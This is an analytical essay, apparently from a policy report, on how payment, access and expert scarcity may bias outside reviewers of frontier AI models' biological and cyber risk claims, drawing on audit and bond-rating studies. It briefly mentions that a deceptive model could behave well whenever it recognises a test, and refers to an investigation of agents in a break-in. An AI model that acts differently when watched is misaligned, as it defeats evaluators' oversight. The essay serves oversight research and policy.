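- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat visits got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest got 40,000 or 35,000.

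Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that were still choosing and paying their own auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants as above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had reported 73% of the plants as just under the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant obeying the law.

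The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants where they had the new terms, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect. Auditors also seemed to become more accurate at plants outside the new system soon after one of their readings was checked, so central payment without checks might have achieved much less.

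Gujarat is also an extreme case. Plants there could make payment depend on a favourable report, which OpenAI, SecureBio and Apollo all rule out. The average audit cost a plant about 24,000 rupees, but taking all the measurements properly at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably invented numbers because they weren't paid enough to collect real ones. This is a reason to be careful about praising unpaid or cheap reviews of AI models, since a reviewer without enough money may do a shallow job whatever it thinks of the developer.

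### Bond ratings after 1974

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The two main agencies stopped charging the investors who used their ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974. For the four years in between, they rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

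Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, Moody's gave the same bond a higher rating on average. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because both agencies were rating the same bonds, a general improvement in the bonds doesn't explain the change.

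S&P's average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, the same as raising one bond in five by a whole category. This lowered the interest rate on an affected bond by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greater, which Jiang and colleagues measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

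This case resembles AI reviews more than Gujarat does, because the agencies were professionals with reputations to protect and nobody had to fabricate anything. If payment had a similar effect on AI reviewers, most verdicts would stay the same and a few borderline ones would come out one step milder. An effect that small would be impossible to detect in the handful of published verdicts on Anthropic's arguments. The bias appeared only where more was at stake, so it would be useful to know each AI reviewer's fee, but fees are usually secret.

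A more innocent explanation is that S&P's ratings rose because they had become more informative. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that the agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers. Both explanations could be partly right, since an agency might learn more from a paying client and also rate it slightly too generously.

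In AI, too, it can be hard to tell whether payment or evidence softened a reviewer's findings. METR took no fee from Anthropic, but judged the risk somewhat lower because of non-public material Anthropic sent. A paid reviewer might also have softened its findings after seeing that material, and an outsider could easily have blamed the fee.

### Audit fees and failing companies

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from company auditors. An auditor that doubts whether a client will survive the next year is supposed to include a "going concern" warning in its opinion. Clients hate these warnings because they can frighten lenders and investors. Audit firms also sell clients other services, such as consulting, so they may lose a lot of income if a client leaves.

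DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between how likely an auditor was to issue a warning and how much the client paid it for audits, for other services or in total. The result held under several statistical approaches. They think auditors had more to lose from damaged reputations and lawsuits than they could gain by pleasing a client.

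Later work doesn't all agree. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors who earned more from other services gave fewer warnings to struggling clients, but that their warnings seemed more accurate. This fits the profession's argument that auditors learn useful things about a company by doing other work for it. The same could be true of SecureBio or Deloitte, which know Anthropic's biological tests well because they helped build them.

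These studies also address a narrower question than the one about AI reviewers. DeFond and colleagues compared clients that paid their auditors more with clients that paid less, but every client paid its own auditor. If client payment made all auditors slightly too lenient, regardless of the amount, the comparison would not show it. The bond study can detect that kind of bias because one agency changed who paid.

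### Whether the comparison holds for AI

A threat model for a rare catastrophe is seldom shown to be wrong, even when it is badly wrong. Other paid reviews are easier to check. Inspectors can measure a factory's pollution again, as they did in Gujarat, typically ten days after the audit. A bond's rating can be compared with whether the bond defaults or is repaid, and a financial audit that gave no warning can be compared with whether the company goes bankrupt within the year.

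Experience would do little to show whether a reviewer was right. A reviewer might endorse a developer's claim that its model adds nothing to the 0.15% baseline yearly chance of an epidemic. If Righetti's figure of 1.0% were correct instead, the reviewer would probably look right for a decade anyway, because the chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be about 90%, compared with 98.5% if the developer were right. If an attack did happen, investigators might still be unable to tell whether AI had made a difference.

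This makes the reassuring audit study less relevant to AI. Reputation and lawsuits restrain an auditor because mistakes come to light while people still remember who made them. A reviewer who wrongly accepts a biological threat model faces little of either, and it's hard to see who would sue before a disaster. Bonuses for accuracy, which seem to have worked in Gujarat, aren't possible either, since nobody can pay them without knowing the right answer. Payment could therefore influence a verdict on a threat model more than it influences an ordinary audit.

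An exaggerated warning is as hard to disprove as a false reassurance. A reviewer whose funders expect danger could overstate the risk for years, because a decade without an epidemic wouldn't refute the warning. Since verdicts are hard to check, bias in either direction is more likely to last, and the direction depends on who is paying and what they want.

It isn't always clear what result a developer wants from a test. A factory owner wants a low pollution reading, but a developer may be happy with a high biology score, since it also advertises how useful the model is to scientists. OpenAI calls its models High for biological risk as a precaution. A contractor that reports alarming abilities may therefore risk less with its client than it appears to. Criticism of the developer's safeguards or reasoning has no such commercial benefit for the client, so payment is more likely to soften it.

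Many of the facts behind a threat model can still be checked. OpenAI and SecureBio both ran the Virology Capabilities Test on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, and got similar scores. A second firm could repeat SecureBio's refusal tests, and engineers could look for traffic that a developer's filters don't cover. But nobody can check in the same way how many people would attempt an attack, how much a model's help would matter to them or how much risk is acceptable. A reviewer's leanings could affect those judgements without anyone being able to prove it.

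## How the prospect of further work affects a verdict

A reviewer paid a fixed fee earns the same whatever it concludes, but it could lose the next job if its verdict is adverse. Developers release new models every few months, so a firm that tests one can reasonably hope to test its successor. OpenAI encourages this hope by saying it wants "sustained relationships built on trusted access" with its outside assessors.

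### What a reviewer could lose

A large firm may stand to lose work other than reviewing. In September 2026, Anthropic chose part of the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning Accenture's staff will work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and the companies' press releases didn't address the possible conflict of interest. If Accenture earns more from promoting the tools than from evaluating the models, an adverse verdict could put much more than the evaluation fee at risk.

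An unpaid nonprofit mostly stands to lose access. METR's *Featured Research* explains that METR uses the access developers give it for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR studies how fast AI is improving, and its measurements would always be out of date if it had to wait for each model's public release. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR says working with non-public models and getting free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

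This dependence will probably grow. Apollo Research (2026) points out that a deceptive model could behave well whenever it recognises a test, and argues that evaluators therefore need to examine models' internal workings, which only the developer can let them do.

A developer can also reduce a reviewer's access without ending it. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days of pre-release access to GPT-6 Astra, but SecureBio got four. According to the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An annoyed developer could take away a few days or limit which employees the reviewer may talk to, and outsiders would probably attribute this to haste. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, is quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) as saying that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good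 side". He thinks the short testing periods result from this imbalance.

Access can be a reward too. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic said in October that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. Anthropic has a sensible reason for this, since an inexperienced firm might accidentally reveal a trade secret. But it also means that a new firm has to get along with Anthropic before it can criticise the company without permission.

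A harsh report could make other developers wary of the reviewer, or of reviewers in general. The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research worried about this when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Reuters reports that they edited their report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. They stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

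This is the clearest public admission that concern about future access affects what AI reviewers write. METR and Redwood seem to have been protecting the practice of outside investigation more than their own income, but they still wrote the report partly with developers' reactions in mind.

### When softening pays

Suppose a reviewer finds a serious flaw in a developer's argument and has to decide whether to say so plainly or to soften the verdict. Four quantities matter:

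- *D* is the added chance of losing the client if the reviewer is candid.
- *V* is the present value of future work for that client.
- *p* is the chance that the flaw later comes to light and people trace the failure to the reviewer.
- *L* is the resulting loss of reputation, and of progress on whatever mission the reviewer has.

A reviewing firm expects to lose *D × V* by being candid and *p × L* by staying silent, so it has a financial incentive to soften its verdict when *D × V* is greater than *p × L*.

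In this invented example, a client is worth $400,000 a year to the reviewer, starting next year, and the discount factor is 0.8, so each year's income counts for 80% as much as the previous year's. Future work is then worth $400,000 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …), or $1.6 million. If a candid verdict raises the chance of losing the client by 25 percentage points, its expected cost is $400,000. If softening the verdict carries a 10% chance of exposure, and exposure would cost $3 million, the expected cost of softening is only $300,000, so the reviewer would do better financially to soften it.

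| Invented case | Cost of candour | Cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures above | $400,000 | $300,000 | Soften |
| Chance of exposure rises from 0.1 to 0.3 | $400,000 | $900,000 | Be candid |
| Added chance of losing the client falls from 0.25 to 0.15 | $240,000 | $300,000 | Be candid |
| Discount factor rises from 0.8 to 0.9 | $900,000 | $300,000 | Soften |

With the other figures unchanged, the two costs are equal when the chance of exposure is about 13%. The last row shows why a stable, long-term client could tempt a firm more than one that will probably leave soon.

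A reviewer that plays down a flaw in a biological threat model will probably not be found out, since years can pass without anything showing that the model was wrong. The chance of being found out is even lower when the reviewer gives its advice privately, because even if the flaw comes out, others may not know that the reviewer had noticed it.

Reuters reports that developers and evaluators have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, to stop trade secrets from leaking. That would make each client more valuable, and a small firm could depend on a single developer for all its embedded work.

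Some evidence from accounting fits both sides of the inequality. A 2005 study by Allen Blay, summarised in Journal of Accountancy, found that auditors who feared losing the client were more likely to give a clean opinion, while those facing a threat of litigation were more likely to give a modified one.

The calculation leaves out motives other than money. A nonprofit that exists to reduce the danger from AI would fail at its purpose by hiding a flaw, even if nobody ever found out. But staff who care about that purpose could also soften a verdict without thinking about money, if they tell themselves that a gentler report will preserve their access and let them do more good later.

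Candour can also attract work. A developer that wants the public to believe its safety claims gets little from a reviewer who never objects, and governments and donors may prefer a firm with a record of unwelcome findings. For such a firm, the work gained through candour could match or even exceed the work lost. Most reviewers probably don't make this calculation. Some will publish what they found because they think it is their job, while others may soften their wording without noticing.

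### Companies that replace their auditors

Companies have an incentive to replace an auditor who is about to issue an unfavourable opinion with one who won't, a practice accountants call opinion shopping. Earlier American researchers concluded that it didn't work, because new auditors' first opinions were generally no more favourable than the old auditors' last ones.

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, used British data and instead compared a company's chances of an unfavourable opinion in the same year with and without a change of auditor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's finances are getting worse, and that the chance of an unfavourable opinion this year is 80% with its old auditor and 50% with a new one. Switching helps the company a lot, but the new auditor may still be at least as likely to issue an unfavourable opinion as the old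 one was last year, when business was better. Lennox estimated the chances under the choice each company didn't make, using data on companies that kept their auditors and companies that changed them, and found that opinion shopping was a highly significant predictor of changes.

*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) applied the method to American companies from 1996 to 1998 and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals. These dismissals came significantly later in the reporting period than others, perhaps because managers waited until they had a better idea of what the auditor would write. Audit committees, the parts of company boards that oversee auditing, were more likely to disapprove of these dismissals than of others. Independent members were also more likely to leave committees that had disapproved, perhaps because they resigned in protest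 or because managers removed them.

The 17% is the share of dismissals that had this motive, whereas *D* is the chance that a harsh auditor gets dismissed, which could be much higher or lower. Still, Lennox's results are evidence that some clients act on expected bad news, even though American companies must promptly disclose a change of auditor.

*Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) used the same method in Spain and found that companies successfully shopped for opinions when they switched audit firms, but not when a different partner from the same firm took over. Other researchers had found successful shopping among partners in China, so how easily a client can shop for a verdict seems to depend on the local market.

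### AI reviewers after criticism

There is no known, well-documented case of an AI developer dropping a reviewer or cutting its access because of criticism. Several reviewers have criticised a developer and then worked with it again. METR found the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate, and in October it published a review of a different section of the August report, according to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which covered the Hugging Face break-in, was embarrassing for OpenAI. OpenAI still engaged METR in November for two more assessments, along with three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

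OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be narrower than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI also restricted the other reviewers, for instance by choosing which employees Apollo may speak to, so this doesn't look like a punishment. It does show that a developer can keep working with a critic and still decide how much the critic sees.

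Apollo's agreement has better publication terms. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This protects Apollo's current reports but does not guarantee further work after the four-month pilot.

SecureBio's experience doesn't clearly show whether publishing criticism affects later access. SecureBio included the unflattering refusal figure in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and ended by thanking OpenAI's team and looking forward to "further engagement" with developers. OpenAI gave it access to the next flagship, Astra, but for only six calendar days, about two fewer than for GPT-5.5. Testers in general were complaining about shorter deadlines that summer, so a rushed release is a much more likely explanation than retaliation.

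Reviewers can also lose access for reasons unrelated to criticism. Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time it had excluded the institute. The institute's director wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly withheld more models because the White House wanted American authorities to test them first (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Practical problems can interrupt access too. A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 LessWrong post, recalled that it had been hard to keep a model running for METR while engineers were overhauling the systems and both organisations kept changing their contacts.

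The claims of actual retaliation are harder to check. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, reports that unnamed insiders said they would lose access if they publicly opposed AI companies. The author wants donors to fund campaigning instead of evaluations and gives no example of anyone who lost access. The report still matters because reviewers who believe the threat may soften their verdicts even if no developer would carry it out.

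In October, OpenAI fired three employees. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two, Mikita Balesni, says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators could lose sources inside the company even if they kept their formal access.

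The lack of a public case is weak evidence that reviewers have nothing to fear. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was all under nondisclosure agreements and that it had no right to share its findings outside the companies. A contractor under similar terms might be unable to say what it had criticised or why the work stopped. A developer also doesn't need to dismiss a reviewer, because it can just not ask again. METR is unusually hard to drop quietly because journalists and researchers follow its work closely. A little-known consultancy could be much more likely than METR to lose the client.

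### Judging one's own work

A reviewer may want to defend its own earlier work as well as keep the client. Deloitte and SecureBio helped build some of Anthropic's biological tests, and SecureBio later reviewed a finished biological argument. Self-review of this kind would be a problem even if the developer guaranteed both firms future work.

Suppose a firm helps write a set of virology tasks and recommends treating any model that scores below 0.8 as safe to release. The developer's new model scores 0.7, and the developer asks the firm whether this shows that the risk is low. The firm can comfortably reply that the developer should have tried harder to get good answers out of the model. Saying that the tasks omit an important route to a weapon, or that the cutoff should have been 0.6, would be more awkward because the firm would be admitting its own mistake. If it licenses the tasks to other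 developers, it would also be telling them that they had bought a poor test.

The firm might also overlook the same things it overlooked when it wrote the tasks, which could lead it to overestimate or underestimate the danger. If success on written tasks is weak evidence of laboratory skill, the people who wrote the tasks may be slow to accept that.

How much this conflict of interest matters depends on the basis for the developer's conclusion. Anthropic's February rating for known weapons depended mostly on its safeguards, so a flaw in the virology tasks would have changed it very little. The rating for novel weapons depended on the model's limited ability, so a firm that had built the tests behind that claim would have had difficulty judging it impartially. SecureBio's credited contributions to the February report were on known weapons, so its conflict is less serious than it first appears.

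### Familiarity with the client

When the US Congress considered requiring companies to change auditors regularly, it asked its audit office, GAO, to study the idea. GAO described the debate as being about how an auditor's long relationship with a client and its wish to keep that client influence its independence. A reviewer in a long relationship could become too trusting, but also learns where the weak points are.

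The Hugging Face investigation shows how useful return visits can be. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps in the data. If they had left after two days, they would have based their conclusions on less complete evidence.

The best evidence that familiarity does harm comes from inspections of working conditions in factories that supply multinational companies. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 inspections of almost 6,000 suppliers by one large auditing firm. Teams reported about 4% fewer violations when a member had inspected the factory before (an average of 6.2 instead of 6.5). Short and colleagues compared inspections of the same factory and adjusted for how many it had already had, so gradual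 improvement doesn't easily explain the difference. The firm assigned inspectors mainly by language and availability, so factories probably weren't choosing lenient ones.

One firm did all the inspections, so it had the same interest in future business whether it sent a familiar inspector or a new one. The result is therefore about familiarity and provides little evidence about how the hope of further work affects inspections. Short and colleagues suggest that returning inspectors concentrate on the problems they found last time and gradually adopt the managers' point of view. The drop in reported violations with a returning inspector was half as large as the 8% drop when the supplier or its agent paid for the inspection. Each additional course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more reported violations, so two courses would roughly cancel out the effect of a returning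 inspector.

Findings on company auditors are more mixed. Carey and Simnett (2006), in *Audit partner tenure and audit quality*, used Australian data from a time when the partner in charge of an audit could stay with a client indefinitely. Long-serving partners were less likely to warn that a struggling company might not survive, and there was some evidence that their clients' profits landed suspiciously close to targets. Long tenure was not linked to abnormal accruals, which are unusual accounting adjustments that can make profits look better or worse than they are.

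In *Exploring the term of the auditor-client relationship and the quality of earnings*, Myers, Myers and Omer (2003) focused on accruals and found that longer relationships generally went with better reporting. They thought auditors who had been with a client longer were better at restraining its managers' extreme accounting decisions.

These findings are compatible. Myers and her co-authors studied the relationship between a company and its auditor, while Carey and Simnett studied individual partners. The two papers also measured different things. Over the years, an auditor could get better at correcting a client's accounts while becoming less willing to publish a warning the client would hate. The warning is closer to an adverse verdict on a threat model, so Carey and Simnett's result is probably more relevant to AI.

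However, fewer warnings don't necessarily mean worse reporting. *Auditor tenure and going concern opinions for bankrupt clients* examined companies that failed. For the four largest audit firms, it found no significant link between how long the auditor had worked for a company and whether it had not warned of the failure. At smaller firms, a longer relationship seemed to harm reporting only in the first years. In all these studies, companies that quarrelled with their auditors may also have parted from them early, so the longer relationships would tend to be the more agreeable ones.

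The accounting professors Singer and Zhang also found that the harm comes early. They studied how long errors in company accounts lasted, and a new auditor's fresh look helped only within the first ten years of a relationship, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2018). Gryphon began working for AI developers in February 2023, so even the oldest of these biosecurity relationships is less than four years old. If AI reviewers resemble auditors, they are in the period when a fresh look would help most.

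## The small number of qualified experts

A developer that wanted a fresh review of its biological or cyber threat model would have few people to ask. The reviewer has to know both how someone could make a weapon or carry out a serious intrusion and how language models behave when tested.

### Why so few people qualify

International treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, so hardly anyone outside a secret programme has recent experience of making them. The people with the closest experience mostly work on defence. Anthropic recruited its red teamers for Claude Mythos 5.1 from chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity. Offensive security is a larger profession because companies pay for penetration tests. But far fewer people can find unknown flaws in well-defended software, the ability on which OpenAI bases its Critical threshold.

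Experts in these subjects can't teach them freely. A biologist who publicly explained exactly why a model's answer was dangerous would give attackers the answer. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the name of the model they tested partly for this kind of reason, and SecureBio keeps several of its tests private. These precautions are sensible, but they prevent newcomers from learning the job by reading old reviews and make it hard for outsiders to judge whether a reviewer is any good.

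Some of the relevant knowledge is classified. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) notes that private auditors may need security clearances when the evidence is sensitive for national security. A clearance isn't always necessary, since RAND (2024) used neither clearances nor classified information in its red-team study of AI and biological attacks. But a reviewer without one might never learn of a route to harm that a government already knows about and the developer's threat model omits.

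Testing an AI model well also requires skill in prompting it, in addition to knowledge of weapons. Anthropic reports that getting the most scientific help from a model is still difficult and error-prone, even for expert researchers with extensive experience using language models. A weapons expert who prompts a model poorly could conclude that it is harmless when it is not.

Developers can work around this shortage by pairing a subject expert with a specialist in language models. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and the contractor Frontier Design Group did this with five PhD biologists. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two teams included experts in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from experts, and the best generalist team beat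 one of the expert teams on every measure.

This suggests that AI might let more people do expert work, although the evidence comes from only five teams. It's less clear that AI would increase the number of qualified reviewers. A reviewer's job is mostly to find what a confidently written plan leaves out, and the plant-disease experts noticed a conflict between several resistance genes that the model had not flagged. In Anthropic's other red teaming, too, people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors.

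### Counting the experts

The outside critics of Mythos 5.1 wrote that the human evaluations behind Anthropic's CB-2 decision might have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. Anthropic's system card confirms the three chemists, but its text doesn't give the size of the biology panel. If that panel had at least two members, and none of them were among the five biologists in the crop exercise, the total is at least ten. But those five were making plans to resist a pathogen, so the number of experts who rated the model's help with weapons could easily be below ten.

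Two of the three chemists scored the model 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning they thought it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third scored it 0. The median was therefore 3. A fourth chemist who also scored it 0 would have lowered the median to 1.5.

Anthropic also noted that no expert had yet given any model a 4, the score for insights that only a few leading experts could provide. This is weak evidence for chemistry, which had only three raters. If a fifth of all qualified chemists would have given Mythos 5.1 a 4, the chance that three chosen at random would include none of them is 0.8³, or about 51%. With ten raters, it would be about 11%. A rater who isn't a leading expert might also fail to recognise a brilliant answer, or mistake it for an error. Anthropic also had other reasons for its decision, including the model's tendency to return to the same design and its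 over-optimistic plans.

An even smaller panel of two experts in defence against chemical weapons tested an earlier model, according to *Section 2* of hugobowne's digest of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. The table compares these panels with other published counts.

| Exercise | Number of experts | Their task |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical red teaming of Mythos Preview | 2 | Probe the model for help with weapons |
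| Chemical red teaming of Mythos 5.1 | 3 | Rate its help with weapons |
| SecureBio's conversations with GPT-5.5 | 3 | Question the model at length |
| Crop-protection exercise | 5 biologists | Write plans with the model's help |
| Bacterial threat prompts | 15 | Rate a model's answers |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 36 | Set the human baseline |
| RNA design task used for Mythos 5.1 | 57 | Set the human baseline |

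The largest group had the least sensitive job, an RNA task that requires no knowledge of weapons. Dyno Therapeutics, which supplied the task, has given it since 2018 to people with both biological and machine-learning skills.

These figures show how many experts an organisation used, which may be far fewer than it could have found. A tight deadline or a small budget could explain the use of only three chemists as well as a shortage could. The critics recommended that Anthropic enlist more experts, which suggests they thought more were available. The supply of reviewers can also grow when there is money to pay them, since SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025, according to Mueller and Donoughe. No one seems to have published an estimate of the total number of qualified experts.

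In October 2025, a British public body awarded a contract to SaferAI, a French organisation that models AI risks, without inviting competing bids. The official reason, given in the notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's contracts website, was an "absence of competition for technical reasons". The notice records one tender, but that is little evidence of a shortage of qualified suppliers because the buyer hadn't invited anyone else.

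### The same firms on several sides

Every leading developer's safety framework mentions biological risk, as Anthropic has observed, so the developers all need similar skills at about the same time. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in their model cards or risk frameworks.

Governments hire SecureBio too. It has a contract with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it belongs to a consortium that advises the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for the most capable models. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes the division of work. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the group, SecureBio assesses biological threats, and SaferAI models risk. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for weapons expertise, and Equistamp for test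 engineering. Over three years, the group will give the AI Office threat models, tests, proposed risk thresholds and assessments of AI models.

Nemesys wrote the bacterial threat prompts with Frontier Design Group, which then ran the crop exercise for Anthropic. If the AI Office wanted a biosecurity firm to check its consortium's threat model, it would have to rule out SecureBio and Nemesys and might hesitate over Frontier Design Group. Anthropic would have a similar problem finding someone to check SecureBio's work. These connections aren't improper, and experts in a subject have often worked together, but it means that the reviewers on a list don't necessarily have independent opinions.

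Government contracts give a reviewer income that no developer controls, but the sums may be modest, and a large developer could still be the more important client. In its tender, the Commission set aside about €1.8 million for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, an average of €100,000 a year for each of the six organisations.

The European contract also shows that having a public buyer doesn't guarantee a separate check. SecureBio will build its existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's assessments. If that test gives too much weight to one barrier to making a weapon, the regulator and the companies it regulates could make the same mistake. The cyber incidents in spring 2026 had a similar cause, because one firm, Irregular, was running tests for four competing developers.

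### Moves between employers

People keep their connections when they change jobs. In the best-documented move in this field, Gryphon's team joined Deloitte in 2024. The number of experts did not change, but their new employer had many more kinds of business to protect.

There doesn't seem to be a public record of how often individuals move between developers, contractors and funders. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the pool of technical experts is small and many of them own equity in AI developers. Someone who reviews a former employer's models while still holding its shares would have a personal stake in the verdict, even at a nonprofit that takes no fees, so a rule about how the firm earns its money wouldn't remove the conflict.

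Developers also hire experts directly. Anthropic used both internal and external specialists to red team Mythos 5.1. Internal experts can see more than outsiders, and employing them is probably good for safety, but it leaves fewer experts for outside reviewers to hire. An expert at a contractor might also hope to work for a developer, and soften a report about it without any pressure from the contractor's management.

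### Who needs whom

The scarcity of qualified experts could make reviewers either more timid or bolder. A specialist in biological risk has perhaps half a dozen large developers to work for, and their staff know one another, so an unwelcome review could lose the specialist more than one contract. A small firm whose staff had spent years learning to test AI models might struggle to sell those skills elsewhere if a developer dropped it.

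When few other reviewers are qualified, replacing one would take a developer months, and the new firm would have to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) lists competition for services among the things that could compromise auditors hired by technology companies. A firm with few competitors should have less reason to worry about a rival that promises to be easier to work with.

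The invented example from the previous section shows how much the number of buyers matters. In it, a candid verdict added 25 percentage points to the chance of losing $1.6 million of future work, so candour had an expected cost of $400,000, compared with $300,000 for softening the verdict. But the example assumed that the firm's staff would sit idle if the client left. If other clients would pay $1.2 million for the same staff time, losing the client would cost the firm only $400,000. The expected cost of candour would then fall to $100,000, making it cheaper than softening.

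A shortage of experts helps the reviewer only if other buyers exist and the reviewer is free to work for them. An exclusive contract or a rule against working for competing developers could remove that benefit. Governments could increase the benefit by buying more reviews themselves, as long as they didn't hire away the few experts developers use and leave nobody to do outside reviews.

A developer that doesn't need a review can ignore even a biosecurity reviewer who would be hard to replace. As long as outside assessments are voluntary, the shortage of experts therefore probably gives reviewers less power than it would if every developer had to buy one. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without disclosing any outside assessment of its chemical and biological risks. A developer could even use the shortage as an excuse for not getting a review.

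METR tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic even after criticising the company's argument about automated research. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because Anthropic may have valued the criticism or may have found METR hard to replace.

If developers and governments want more reviews than qualified firms can supply, the shortage should on balance make reviewers bolder. At present, though, a few developers choose whether to buy reviews, what to buy and how much to disclose, so most small firms are probably under more pressure to be cautious than to be bold.

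### When experts share a mistake

Reviewers with no bad incentives can still all make the same mistake. Many biosecurity experts learned from the same few cases, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological attacks in the 1990s and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. If they expect future attackers to fail as Aum did, they may all overlook a case in which an AI model would solve the attackers' main problem. The same training could also lead them all to exaggerate a danger.

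Ackerman and colleagues point out that test writers often, and understandably, replace recognised weapons agents with less dangerous ones. But the published information about the two kinds differs, so a model's ability with the substitutes may not match its ability with the real agents. A reviewer who adds a second test with the same substitution won't discover the mismatch. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, call for tests built around the key elements of a successful attack, which could expose some of what these tests miss.

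Reviewers also depend on what the developer shows them. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors may examine what is easiest to inspect instead of what matters most for risk. For example, a whole panel of biologists could have missed Anthropic's unfiltered traffic.

Statisticians have a simple way to express how much shared error reduces the value of a panel. Suppose that *n* reviewers each estimate the same quantity, such as the yearly probability of an AI-assisted epidemic, and that someone averages their answers. If their errors are unrelated, the variance of the average (its typical squared error) is one reviewer's variance divided by *n*. If each pair of reviewers has errors with correlation *r*, that figure must be multiplied by 1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*. The panel is therefore as good as a smaller panel of unrelated reviewers, whose size is:

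effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7.

| Reviewers | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

If reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an enormous panel is no more accurate than two reviewers with unrelated errors, provided that each of the two is as accurate as the panel's individual members. Anthropic could triple its panel of chemists and gain little if the new chemists had the same training and saw the same evidence as the existing ones.

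The formula assumes that all the reviewers are equally accurate, that every pair's errors are equally correlated, and that their answers count equally in the average. It also assumes that the reviewers don't share a fixed bias, since averaging wouldn't remove it. Real panels break these assumptions. A chemist and a specialist in terrorist operations probably have less correlated errors than two virologists, but one of them may know much less about a given step.

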